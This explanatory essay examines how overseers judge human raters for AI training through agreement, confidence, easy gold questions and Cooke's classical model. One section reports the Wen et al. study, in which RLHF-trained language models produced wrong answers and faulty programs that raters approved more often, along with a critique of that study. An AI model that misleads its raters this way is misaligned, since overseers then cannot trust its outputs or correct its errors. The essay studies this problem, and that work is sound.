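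### When most raters get some items wrong

Agreement can rank the wrong people highest even when raters are right most of the time overall. So an overseer isn't safe just because raters who are right less than half the time overall seem unlikely to be hired.

Kurvers and colleagues separated the cases in their data into "kind" ones, which most people got right, and "wicked" ones, which most people got wrong. People who agreed more with the others were also more accurate on kind cases, but not on wicked ones. Their method found people who were good overall, but not those who could solve the wicked cases.

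Suppose 80% of the items in a batch are kind and 20% are wicked. The raters have the accuracies below, and their errors are independent within each type.

| | Kind items | Wicked items | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool average | 90% | 25% | 77% | 78% |
| Expert | 95% | 90% | 94% | 75% |
| Ordinary rater | 95% | 20% | 80% | 82% |

The pool is right 77% of the time. The expert is 14 points more accurate than the ordinary rater but agrees with the pool 7 points less. Both agree with the pool on 86% of the kind items. On the wicked items, the expert agrees with the pool only 30% of the time, because being right means differing from most colleagues. The ordinary rater agrees with the pool on 65% of the wicked items, mostly by making the same mistakes.

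An overseer who applied the formula to the overall accuracies alone would predict 74% agreement for the expert and 66% for the ordinary rater. The first prediction is nearly right, but the second is 16 points too low. The formula assumes that a rater's chance of being right on an item doesn't depend on whether the others are right. Here that chance depends heavily on whether the others are right, because the ordinary rater and the pool get the same items wrong. Kurvers and colleagues warn that the link between agreement and accuracy can break down when correlations differ between groups of raters or cases. They found no sign of this in their four datasets and left it out of their simulations.

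The formula still works for each type of item separately. The difference between the two raters' agreement is

Σ (share of items) × (expert's accuracy − ordinary rater's accuracy) × (2m − 1),

summed over the two types, with *m* as the pool's accuracy on that type. The kind items contribute nothing, because both raters are equally good at them. The wicked items contribute 0.2 × 0.7 × (−0.5), or minus 7 percentage points. If the expert were perfect on kind items, agreement would rise only to 78%, still below the ordinary rater's 82%.

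Using the majority's answers as the key widens the gap. In a large pool, the majority is right on nearly all the kind items and wrong on nearly all the wicked ones. The expert scores 78% against that key, and the ordinary rater scores 92%. If the pass mark is 80%, the expert will fail a long enough test and the ordinary rater will pass.

This can happen without trick questions. Suppose five raters have accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and everyone finds the same items hard, so each rater gets right everything a weaker rater does, plus some more. Two raters then disagree only on the items that the stronger one gets right and the weaker one gets wrong. The best and worst raters each agree with the other four 75% of the time on average, while the middle rater has the highest agreement, at 85%. When items vary mainly in difficulty, the rater with the highest agreement is the most typical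 one.

Real raters often find the same cases hard. If the 13 radiologists had made errors independently, an accuracy of 81% on yes/no questions would have produced about 69% agreement between pairs, but they agreed 82% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues also found that calculations assuming constant, independent accuracy consistently overestimated how often the group's combined labels were right. They attribute this to doctors missing complex cases more often than simple ones. Some of the extra agreement could also come from cases where the radiologists agreed on the right answer and the reference label was wrong.

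The rate of agreement between raters limits how accurate they can be on average. When two raters give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so a group's average error rate must be at least half the rate at which pairs disagree. The radiologists disagreed 18% of the time, so their average accuracy could not have been above 91%. If agreement is low, an overseer can conclude that the raters are making many mistakes or that the question has no single answer, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that the raters are accurate.

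Suppose two members of the pool in the table answer every item independently, and the overseer sends only their disagreements to discussion. By the same arithmetic, they agree on 78% of the items, and about 85% of those shared answers are right, compared with 77% for one person working alone. But wicked items still make up 16% of the agreed items, compared with 20% of the original batch. On about 12 of every 100 items, both people give the same wrong answer, so those items skip the discussion, where somebody might have noticed the mistake. Matches on long numbers or formulas would deserve more trust than these yes/no matches.

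### What happens when the overseer removes the dissenters

Overseers use agreement rates to decide which raters to keep, which changes the pool that the remaining raters are compared with. Suppose a large pool is 30% experts and 70% ordinary raters, with the same accuracies as in the table and the same mix of items. The pool's accuracy is 84%, and two members picked at random agree 83% of the time. An expert agrees with the pool 81% of the time and an ordinary rater just over 83%.

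The overseer now removes the 30% of raters with the lowest agreement. If there are enough items to measure agreement reliably, these raters are the experts. Accuracy falls from 84% to 80% without them, but agreement in the remaining pool rises from 83% to 86%, so the clean-up seems to have worked.

Then a new expert applies who is as good as those who were removed. This expert agrees with the remaining raters only 78% of the time, compared with 86% for an ordinary applicant. The difference was about 2 percentage points before the clean-up and is now 8, so each round of removals makes the next expert easier to mistake for a bad rater.

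Whether an item is wicked depends on who is in the pool as well as on the item. In this example, if experts made up more than 43% of the pool, most raters would get the difficult items right, and agreement would start to favor the experts. An overseer with a good source of experts could therefore hire enough of them to make agreement useful again, but would first have to recognize them by some means other than agreement.

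Checking who is right when raters disagree is also cheaper than counting their disagreements. In the original mixed batch, the expert is right in 84% of disagreements with a randomly chosen colleague, while the ordinary rater is right in only 58%. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference because it counts every disagreement equally against both people. If specialists can settle an item in a day or two, an overseer could pay them to settle a few dozen disagreements before removing anyone. If nobody can settle them, the overseer knows that the dissenter is unusual but can't tell whether the dissenter is better or worse than the others.

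## Why do confidently wrong raters pass?

When two raters disagree about an item that nobody can settle, the overseer can ask how sure each of them is and side with the surer one. This helps on most questions, because people tend to feel surer when they are right. But psychologists have found that confidence depends on how popular an answer is rather than whether it is true. A rater who makes common mistakes can therefore be sure of them and share them with colleagues, and so pass checks of both confidence and agreement.

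### Confidence follows the popular answer

The psychologist Asher Koriat reached this finding through a puzzling result in a 1975 experiment. He gave people two words from a foreign language, such as "chou" and "mei", and asked which meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". The participants had never heard of some of the languages, yet they were right 58% of the time. They also seemed to know when they were right, since their accuracy was 54% on answers they called wild guesses and 66% on the answers they were surest of.

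*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) examines whether people's confidence in a translation is related to its being right or to its being the most popular choice. The right translation was usually also the most popular, so a second experiment included many word pairs that most people got wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. On pairs with no clear favorite, confidence was unrelated to being right. Koriat later found the same pattern in general-knowledge questions.

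In an example from *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), the surer of two people who disagree is more likely to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

Brewer and Sampaio found a similar pattern in memory. They showed people sentences, then later asked them which ones they had seen and to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. On ordinary sentences, accuracy averaged 71%, and people were more confident when right (5.4) than when wrong (4.8). On sentences designed to mislead memory, accuracy averaged 31%, and people were more confident when wrong (5.8) than when right (5.0).

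Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains the pattern by comparing a person answering a question to a pollster. The question brings to mind a sample of cues, which are facts, associations and hunches. The person chooses the answer that most of the cues favor, and feels sure if nearly all of them do. People draw their cues from a largely shared stock, so an answer that most of that stock favors will be both popular and confidently held.

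Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the cues about Australia's capital favor Sydney, and that each person draws five cues at random and chooses the city that most of them favor. Then 84% of people choose Sydney. All five cues agree for one in five of the people who choose Sydney, but for only about one in 70 of those who choose Canberra. If one person from each group compare their cues, the person who chose Sydney has the more one-sided set 55% of the time, the person who chose Canberra does 8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If 70% of the cues about Norway's capital favor Oslo, the figures are the same, but the confident majority is right.

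In Koriat's account, confidence measures how likely people would be to choose the same answer again (reliability), but they report it as if it measured how likely the answer is to be correct (validity). They also judge the evidence more by how easily it comes to mind than by its content. People were less confident in an answer when researchers asked them for four supporting reasons than when they were asked for only one, presumably because the extra reasons were hard to find.

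The model fits people better when they work out an answer than when they already know it. Somebody who has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra doesn't need to weigh five hunches, and can be certain and right while in the minority. The same may be true of an expert who recognises a known flaw in a proof, but probably not of one who has to judge the proof from general impressions.

### When the surer person decides

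In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat tested what happens if the surer person decides. Participants answered two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat put these ratings on a common scale so that people who are always confident wouldn't dominate. He then paired participants on paper, without letting them talk, and took the surer member's answer to each question. He compared the resulting answers with those of each pair's more accurate member.

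The first study gave 38 people a visual task, with items sampled at random from all possible items. Across 19 pairs, the surer member's answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better individual, and were more accurate in 18 of the pairs. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9%. A second study, on the areas and populations of European countries, also found that the surer person's answers were better.

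Koriat then reanalysed two experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Both included many items chosen because most people would get them wrong.

| Whose answers | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The surer person's | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| The better individual's | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The less sure person's | 79.2% | 31.9% |

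On items that most people got wrong, following the surer member of a pair was worse than relying on either member alone, and following the less sure member was best. The two members' answers were almost uncorrelated, so we can estimate how often the surer one was right when they disagreed. That was about 61% of the time on items most people got right and about 34% on items most people got wrong.

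These were quick judgments between two options, whereas professional raters may spend hours on an item and look for new evidence. Koriat and Adiv (2015) review similar results from several domains, so the pattern isn't limited to lines and shapes. It is less certain to hold for specialists, but an overseer shouldn't assume they are exempt.

### Two checks that admit the same raters

Requiring raters to be confident as well as to agree with their colleagues tells an overseer little more than requiring agreement alone if confidence and agreement both follow an answer's popularity. Meeting both requirements would be much better evidence of accuracy than meeting one if the two were independent signs of it.

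In the five-cue example, suppose 80% of the items are like Norway's capital, where 70% of the cues favor the right answer, and 20% are like Australia's, where 70% favor the wrong one. An answer counts as "sure" if at least four of the five cues support it.

| Answers the overseer keeps | Share kept | Share of those that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70% |
| Sure answers | 56% | 77% |
| Answers that match the majority | 84% | 80% |
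| Sure answers that match the majority | 53% | 80% |

Each check works on its own, but adding the confidence check to the agreement check discards more than a third of the remaining answers without making the rest more accurate. An overseer who treated the checks as independent would expect 85% of the final set to be right, but only 80% is, because confident majority answers are just as common per wicked item as per kind item.

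This exact result depends on the cues being equally one-sided on both types of item. If they are more one-sided on kind items, confidence will add some information. This was slightly true of Koriat's lines and shapes, where about 83% of answers were the popular one on kind items, compared with about 74% on wicked ones.

A rater with the usual misconceptions can pass checks for both confidence and agreement for the same reason, while a better rater who reasons from the same cues to an unpopular answer will tend to fail both. Checks for speed and repeatability have the same weakness, because Koriat found that people choose popular answers faster and more consistently on different occasions. A rater who is quick, consistent, confident and in agreement with everyone else may therefore be passing all four checks because of the same cues.

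A rater who often confidently disagrees with the others deserves a closer look. That rater may know something the others don't, or may be badly mistaken. The overseer can't tell which from the rater's confidence alone, but might find out by asking for evidence.

### Outputs trained to win approval

In Koriat's experiments, a researcher chose the misleading lines, shapes and questions. RLHF, however, changes the outputs that raters judge, so if raters favor confident wording or tidy evidence, training can produce more of both, including in wrong answers.

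Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first with a reward model that imitated either people's judgments of similar arguments or their general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded the second for programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, raters had written only about two simple tests per program.

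For each task, raters then judged the model's outputs for 250 questions, both before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

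| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but raters approved them more often, by 14.3 percentage points in programming and by 6.0 and 9.4 points in the two versions of the passage task. In one case, a trained model's program passed all four tests a rater wrote, and the rater was 100% confident it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

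Wen and colleagues had screened these raters. They hired 45 people for the passage task, had each judge ten practice arguments and kept 35. They dismissed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also kept ten of 20 programmers after removing people who cheated or were careless. Those ten kept up their effort. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of them made more errors.

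Raters' stated confidence gives weaker evidence. After the model was trained, raters marked more of its wrong answers to passage questions as correct with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, which Wen and colleagues attribute to raters knowing that the problems were hard. But the programmers' pay encouraged them to claim certainty. A correct judgment earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2. A rater with probability *p* of being right could expect 1 + 8*p* dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2*p* for claiming 75%, so claiming certainty paid better on average whenever *p* was above one in six. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence levels as true probabilities.

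Such training could also weaken agreement checks. In programming, the raters' accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3%. If errors are independent, as the agreement formula assumes, a rater 10 percentage points more accurate than another would have agreed with colleagues almost 4 points more often before training, but less than 1 point more often afterwards. In the first version of the passage task, accuracy fell to 41.5%, low enough that agreement would favor the less accurate raters.

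### How much of this survives criticism

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the training code may have caused much of the effect. In the passage task, the code cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, it rated 86% to 88% of the cut ones as containing too little information. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

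Chandna and colleagues retrained the version that used general preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and prompts to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Full passages therefore seem to explain most of the improvement, while the new model or the new prompts stopped the fall in accuracy.

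In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the length limit may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read, but they did not retrain the programming model. They did not repeat the human study for either task.

The criticism makes the 2024 results poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads raters. In *Position*, which Fluri co-wrote, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that many studies of humanlike misbehavior in models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

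The finding about the raters is harder to dismiss. They had the full passages, although three minutes was too short to read one carefully, and they still approved more wrong answers after the language model was trained. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because human evaluation is limited in the same way. This defence is weak if the experiment is meant to test ordinary training. It is more persuasive for tasks too hard for the raters, because if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a reward model won't learn the difference from their ratings, even if it is given the full passages.

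### Are wicked items too rare to matter?

Most items in real work may be kind. Raters were well above chance in all four datasets that Kurvers and colleagues examined, and Koriat had to seek out misleading items to reverse his results. In his figures for lines and shapes, trusting the surer person raises accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on kind items and lowers it by 6.7 on wicked ones, so it improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items are wicked. Koriat concludes that the rule is generally useful for someone who can't tell the two types apart.

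But selecting outputs for approval changes the mix of errors that raters face. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs: 700 are right, 240 contain obvious errors and 60 contain convincing ones. A typical rater approves 90% of the right outputs, 10% of those with obvious errors and 80% of those with convincing errors. The developer keeps the approved outputs, has raters judge them afresh, and filters again.

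| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 700 | 630 | 567 |
| Obvious errors | 240 | 24 | 2 |
| Convincing errors | 60 | 48 | 38 |
| Share of errors that a typical rater catches | 76% | 43% | 24% |
| The same rater's overall accuracy | 86% | 85% | 86% |

Filtering cuts the share of outputs that are wrong from 30% to 7%. Wicked items stay at 6% or 7% of all outputs, so the work still looks kind, but they grow from a fifth of the errors to nearly all of them. The raters are as skilled as before and their overall accuracy is almost unchanged, yet they now miss three-quarters of the errors. An overseer who tests them with gold questions from before the filtering won't notice the change.

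Any process that keeps what raters approve has this effect, as long as some errors are more convincing than others. RLHF trains a model instead of just filtering its outputs, so it could also turn obvious errors into convincing ones, or produce new convincing errors. That would raise the wicked share of all the work, meaning the share that most raters get wrong. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence of this. After RLHF, the average approval rate for wrong answers about a passage rose from below half to above half, while the rate for wrong programs stayed just under half. But they measured averages and did not count how many items most raters got wrong, and the faults in the training setup probably made the effect larger.

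The evidence therefore suggests that training may make more items wicked, but it isn't enough to estimate how often this happens in commercial systems. The retrained model's rise to 72% accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because Chandna and colleagues didn't test whether people found its remaining errors more convincing.

### What approval adds to the harm

A confidently wrong rater makes the same mistakes before and after passing a test, but the overseer reviews fewer of the rater's approvals afterward. The rater approves 48 of the 60 convincing errors in the first batch. Suppose that while the rater is new, a specialist reviews every approval and catches half of the errors, so 24 get through. Once the rater is certified, the specialist reviews only one approval in ten, and about 46 get through.

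The overseer may also give certified raters more weight when combining judgments. For independent yes/no judgments from raters of accuracy *p*, the best weight for each vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the earlier example, the expert's true accuracy is 94% and the ordinary rater's is 80%, so the expert's vote should count about twice as much. An overseer who relies on their scores against the majority's answers, 78% for the expert and 92% for the ordinary rater, will instead count the ordinary rater's vote almost twice as much, including on the wicked items, where the expert is needed most.

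When a reward model learns from the combined judgments, mistakes in different directions partly cancel out, but a mistake that most certified raters share looks the same in the data as a real preference. Wen and colleagues point out that the same errors can mislead developers too, so developers may not catch this by looking at a few outputs themselves.

Successful raters may also help write the next test. In Khan's hotline team, the most senior annotator helps transcribe the gold recordings. If a confidently wrong rater reaches that position, their mistakes enter the answer key. New raters who make the same mistakes will then pass, and those who answer correctly will lose marks.

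## Can questions with easy answers vouch for work on hard ones?

An overseer can keep most mistakes out of the answer key by using only questions whose answers are beyond doubt, but those questions will usually be easier than the real work. For example, an overseer who can't follow a 40-page proof can still test raters on one-page textbook proofs. In this method, called easy-task gold, the overseer scores raters on tasks that somebody can judge and infers from the scores how good their work is on tasks that nobody can judge.

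### What easy gold catches

Easy gold is a good way to find people who aren't really doing the job. Someone who clicks at random on 20 yes/no questions has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. Someone who has misread the instructions and marks correct proofs as incorrect will score close to zero. If a specialist takes the entry quiz and then hands the account to a friend, easy gold during the job will expose the friend if the friend can't do the easy tasks. Carelessness, fraud and misread instructions spoil hard work as well as easy work, so removing these raters helps at any level of difficulty.

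But raters may recognise easy gold questions. If every real item is a long proof, a one-page proof is obviously a test, and a good score on it shows only that the rater can be careful when they know they are being checked. The overseer can hide the gold questions among other one-page proofs, but then has to pay for judgments that nobody needs.

### Why strong and weak raters both pass

Even if raters never spot the gold, a good score on easy questions is weak evidence of ability. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, make it possible to work out how weak. They place raters' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

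P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A rater whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. Suppose the gold questions have a difficulty of −1 and the real work a difficulty of 3.

| Rater | Accuracy on easy gold | Accuracy on real work | Chance of a perfect score on 20 easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 95% | 27% | 38% |
| Ability 4 | 99% | 73% | 87% |

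With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, more than 99% of each kind of rater pass. Requiring a perfect score helps a little. If 100 raters of each kind apply, about 125 pass, and their average accuracy on the real work is 59%, compared with 50% for all 200 applicants. A correct answer to one question as hard as the real work would be better evidence that a rater is the stronger kind than a perfect score on this test. The stronger rater is 2.7 times as likely as the weaker one to answer the hard question correctly, but only 2.3 times as likely to get all 20 easy questions right.

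According to the model, a long enough easy test would still tell stronger raters from weaker ones. With 200 easy questions and a pass mark of 196, about 99% of the stronger raters pass and only 4% of the weaker ones. But this test separates raters by how often they slip on questions they nearly always get right, and lack of ability isn't the only cause of slips. If a stronger rater gets distracted on one item in 20 and answers it wrong each time, their accuracy on the easy questions falls to 94%, just below the weaker rater's 95%. On the real work, the distracted rater would still be right 69% of the time and the weaker one 27%.

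### When ability is not one thing

Hard questions often need different knowledge from easy ones, contrary to the model's assumption that they need more of the same ability. Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, give the example of deciding whether the instrument in a photograph is a violin or a viola. Almost anyone can tell a violin from a trumpet, but a perfect record on such pairs doesn't show that a rater knows what a viola looks like. Kovashka and colleagues say that raters need extra training and testing on distinctions this fine.

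Hard questions can also mislead people, and then more ability may at first lower accuracy. Suppose raters must say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Someone who knows nothing about Australia guesses and is right half the time. Someone who has heard of Sydney picks it and is wrong, and someone who knows a little more picks Canberra. The model can't describe a question like this, because it assumes that a more able rater always has a better chance of being right than a less able one. Easy gold also can't distinguish the expert from the ordinary rater in the earlier example of kind and wicked items. They differed only on the wicked items, so if all the gold is kind, they will have the same expected score however long the test is.

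More flexible models exist. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, developed one for raters and applied it to dentists' readings of X-rays and to crowdworkers' judgments of whether one sentence implies another. Besides difficulty, each item has a discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates able raters from less able ones, and a chance of being guessed:

P(right) = guess + (1 − guess) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty))).

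With a guessing chance of 50% and a discrimination of 1, the two raters in the table would be right on 63% and 87% of the real work, instead of 27% and 73%. The 27% is worse than tossing a coin, which is possible on yes/no questions only if something about the questions misleads the rater. The formula with guessing rules this out, because it never puts a rater below the guessing chance. Choosing between the formulas therefore means assuming whether or not hard questions can mislead raters, and scores on easy gold questions can't show if that assumption is right.

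### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long had to rely on expert answers that nobody can check. A government may need to know how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, or how a new parasite will affect oysters, before anyone has the data. The best-known method for testing the experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts ask each expert the questions of interest, along with seed questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or soon will. Each expert's score on the seed questions determines how much weight their answers to the questions of interest get.

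Seed questions have known answers, but they are not easy. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and experts had to estimate how many contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Experts aren't expected to know this number. The question tests whether they know how uncertain they are, so they give three figures: a middle estimate, a low one that the truth should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high one that it should exceed only 5% of the time.

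Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the scoring. An expert's three figures divide the possible answers to each question into four ranges. Over many questions, the truth should fall in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that actually fell in a range and *p* the share that should have, the analysts calculate

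2M × Σ s · ln(s/p), summed over the four ranges.

They then convert the result into a probability, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This probability, the calibration score, is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With ten seed questions, the best possible result is one, four, four and one true answers in the four ranges, which scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges are too narrow might get three, two, two and three, which scores about 0.002.

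An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so a second score rewards narrow ones. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that makes the group's combined answer score best on the seeds. Calibration usually determines the weights, because it varies far more between experts than the second score does. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

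These scores show that credentials do little to guarantee good calibration. Of the 530 experts whose results Cooke and colleagues had collected by 2020, about three-quarters failed a standard statistical test of whether they were well calibrated. Easy gold questions could not have revealed this, because a person who is always certain looks well calibrated on questions that nearly everyone gets right.

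### Do the weights work on new questions?

The weighted answers beat a simple average of the experts' answers on the seed questions in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. This is poor evidence that the weighting works, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those questions. Ideally, researchers would test the weights on the questions of interest, but the answers to those rarely become known. They therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

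*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews the early results, which were mixed. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Weighting beat the simple average in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but found no significant difference when they extended it to 40.

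Cooke objects that removing one seed at a time is biased against the weights, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. This forecast is then tested on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a seed tends to shift weight towards the experts who did badly on it. The objection is sound within limits, but it comes from the method's inventor, who is also an author of the main studies supporting the method.

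Later tests removed larger groups of seeds. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing the seeds in 62 studies, and weighting beat the simple average in 45. Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's program on their 33 newer studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seeds. Weighting did better in 26 of them, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. By 2020, the count was 42 of 49 studies.

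"Beat" here means a higher product of the two scores, so the weighted answers can win despite worse calibration. On seeds not used to set the weights, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the simple average. They still won because their ranges were much narrower. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and for many decisions it is, since a range that covers almost everything is useless. But the weights don't help somebody who cares mainly about whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. The weights also somewhat improved the middle estimates, which were closer to the truth than the simple average's in 74% of Eggstaff's comparisons.

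Weighting can still fail in individual studies. In one that Colson and Cooke call San Diego, it scored better than the simple average on the full set of seeds but worse on held-out seeds, no matter how many seeds they used to set the weights. The gains from weighting were largest in studies where one expert did so well that the method gave that person all the weight.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the experts, creating imaginary experts whose answers came from several people. If real experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others across the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that this result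 might not carry over to the questions of interest if something particular to the seed questions caused the differences.

### Choosing the seed questions

The classical model thus depends on the same assumption as easy gold, that people who do well on one set of questions will do well on another. Its users try to make this more plausible by choosing seeds that resemble the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the future in the same field. If experts must estimate in November what vaccination rates will be in 2030, good seeds would be questions about recent rates that will appear in an official report in December. Recent results that the experts haven't seen and future results from a neighboring field are acceptable. Past results from a neighboring field are a last resort.

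They also want seed questions to have the same format as the questions of interest and require the same kind of reasoning, not just recall of facts. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at putting ranges on single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another, even though both tasks involve uncertainty about the same subject.

In *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022) compared weights based on relevant seed questions with weights based on seeds outside the experts' field, and found no appreciable difference in how well the weighted answers performed. This might mean that judging one's own uncertainty is a general skill, which any difficult question can test. But the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields, and weighting did not improve calibration over a simple average, so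 the relevant seeds may not have been much use either. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seeds to weight everyone equally. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) write in their review, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, that little is known about what makes a good seed question.

The number of seed questions matters too. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions, and still does 14% of the time with ten. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

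An overseer of AI raters could borrow the method by asking raters how likely each output is to be correct and checking those probabilities on gold questions. None of the studies above tested this. One difficulty is that almost all the method's applications involve quantities, such as the number of infected samples. Another is that the version for yes/no questions needs many more seeds, as Hanea and Nane note.

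A rater can also be well calibrated on the gold and badly calibrated on the work. Suppose a rater reports 90% confidence in every judgment but is right on 90% of kind items and only 25% of wicked ones. If the gold is all kind, this rater looks perfectly calibrated. In a batch with 20% wicked items, the rater is right only 77% of the time, and reports the same 90% confidence in the errors the overseer most needs to know about. Seeds would expose the problem only if they included wicked items whose answers the overseer knew.

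### Gold graded by difficulty

An overseer can write gold questions at several levels of difficulty, up to the hardest whose answers anyone can establish. The overseer can then plot how each rater's accuracy changes with difficulty and extend the curve to estimate accuracy on the real work.

Harder gold questions make better use of the known answers. In the simple item-response model, the raters with abilities of 2 and 4 are right on 50% and 88% of questions at a difficulty of 2. With 20 such questions and a pass mark of 16, fewer than 1% of the weaker raters pass and about 92% of the stronger ones do. The real work has a difficulty of 3, so gold questions can be easier than the work as long as they are hard enough for the weaker raters to start failing.

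A falling accuracy curve is a good reason to distrust a rater on harder work. If accuracy drops from 95% on easy gold questions to 60% on the hardest, it is unlikely to recover on questions that are harder still, and the overseer can keep that rater on the easier items. Before doing that, the overseer should recheck the hardest answer keys, which are the most likely to be wrong. If a fifth of the yes/no keys at the top level have random errors, a rater who is right 95% of the time at every level will appear to fall to 77% there. The curve also can't show whether the rater lacked knowledge or ran out of time, and more time would fix only the second problem.

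A curve that stays high is harder to interpret, because it shows that the rater's limit lies beyond the hardest gold question but not how far beyond. A rater who relies on a rule that works for every gold question will have a perfect record until the first real item where the rule fails.

Even when the curve has begun to fall, the forecast depends heavily on the formula. Suppose the overseer has gold answers to yes/no questions up to difficulty 1. The first row below comes from the simple model, with ability 2. The second comes from the model with a 50% chance of guessing right, ability 0.88 and discrimination 1.2.

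| Difficulty | −1 (gold) | 0 (gold) | 1 (gold) | 2 (no gold) | 3 (no gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model with guessing | 95% | 87% | 73% | 60% | 54% |

The two rows differ on the gold questions at only one level, by one percentage point, and the overseer would need thousands of gold questions at that level to tell which row is right. At a difficulty of 3, the rows differ by 27 points. If the first is right, most of the rater's judgments there are wrong, and if the second is right, the judgments are slightly better than guesses. More gold questions at the easy levels would make the measured part of the curve more precise but would do little to show which row is right. Gold questions at a difficulty of 2 would help much more, if anyone could write them.

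To use the curve, the overseer must also know how difficult each real item is. Test designers usually measure difficulty by counting how many people get a question wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. Han and colleagues suggest that other information could help estimate difficulty, such as the school grade of the textbook a problem came from. An overseer might similarly use the length of a proof or the time specialists spend on it. These are reasonable guides to how much work an item takes, but less reliable for judging how easily it misleads people.

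Asking raters which items they found hard has the same weakness. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one rater was completely confident in a faulty program and would presumably have called it easy to judge. An overseer who accepted that answer would put the program at the easy end of the curve, where the rater's expected accuracy is highest.

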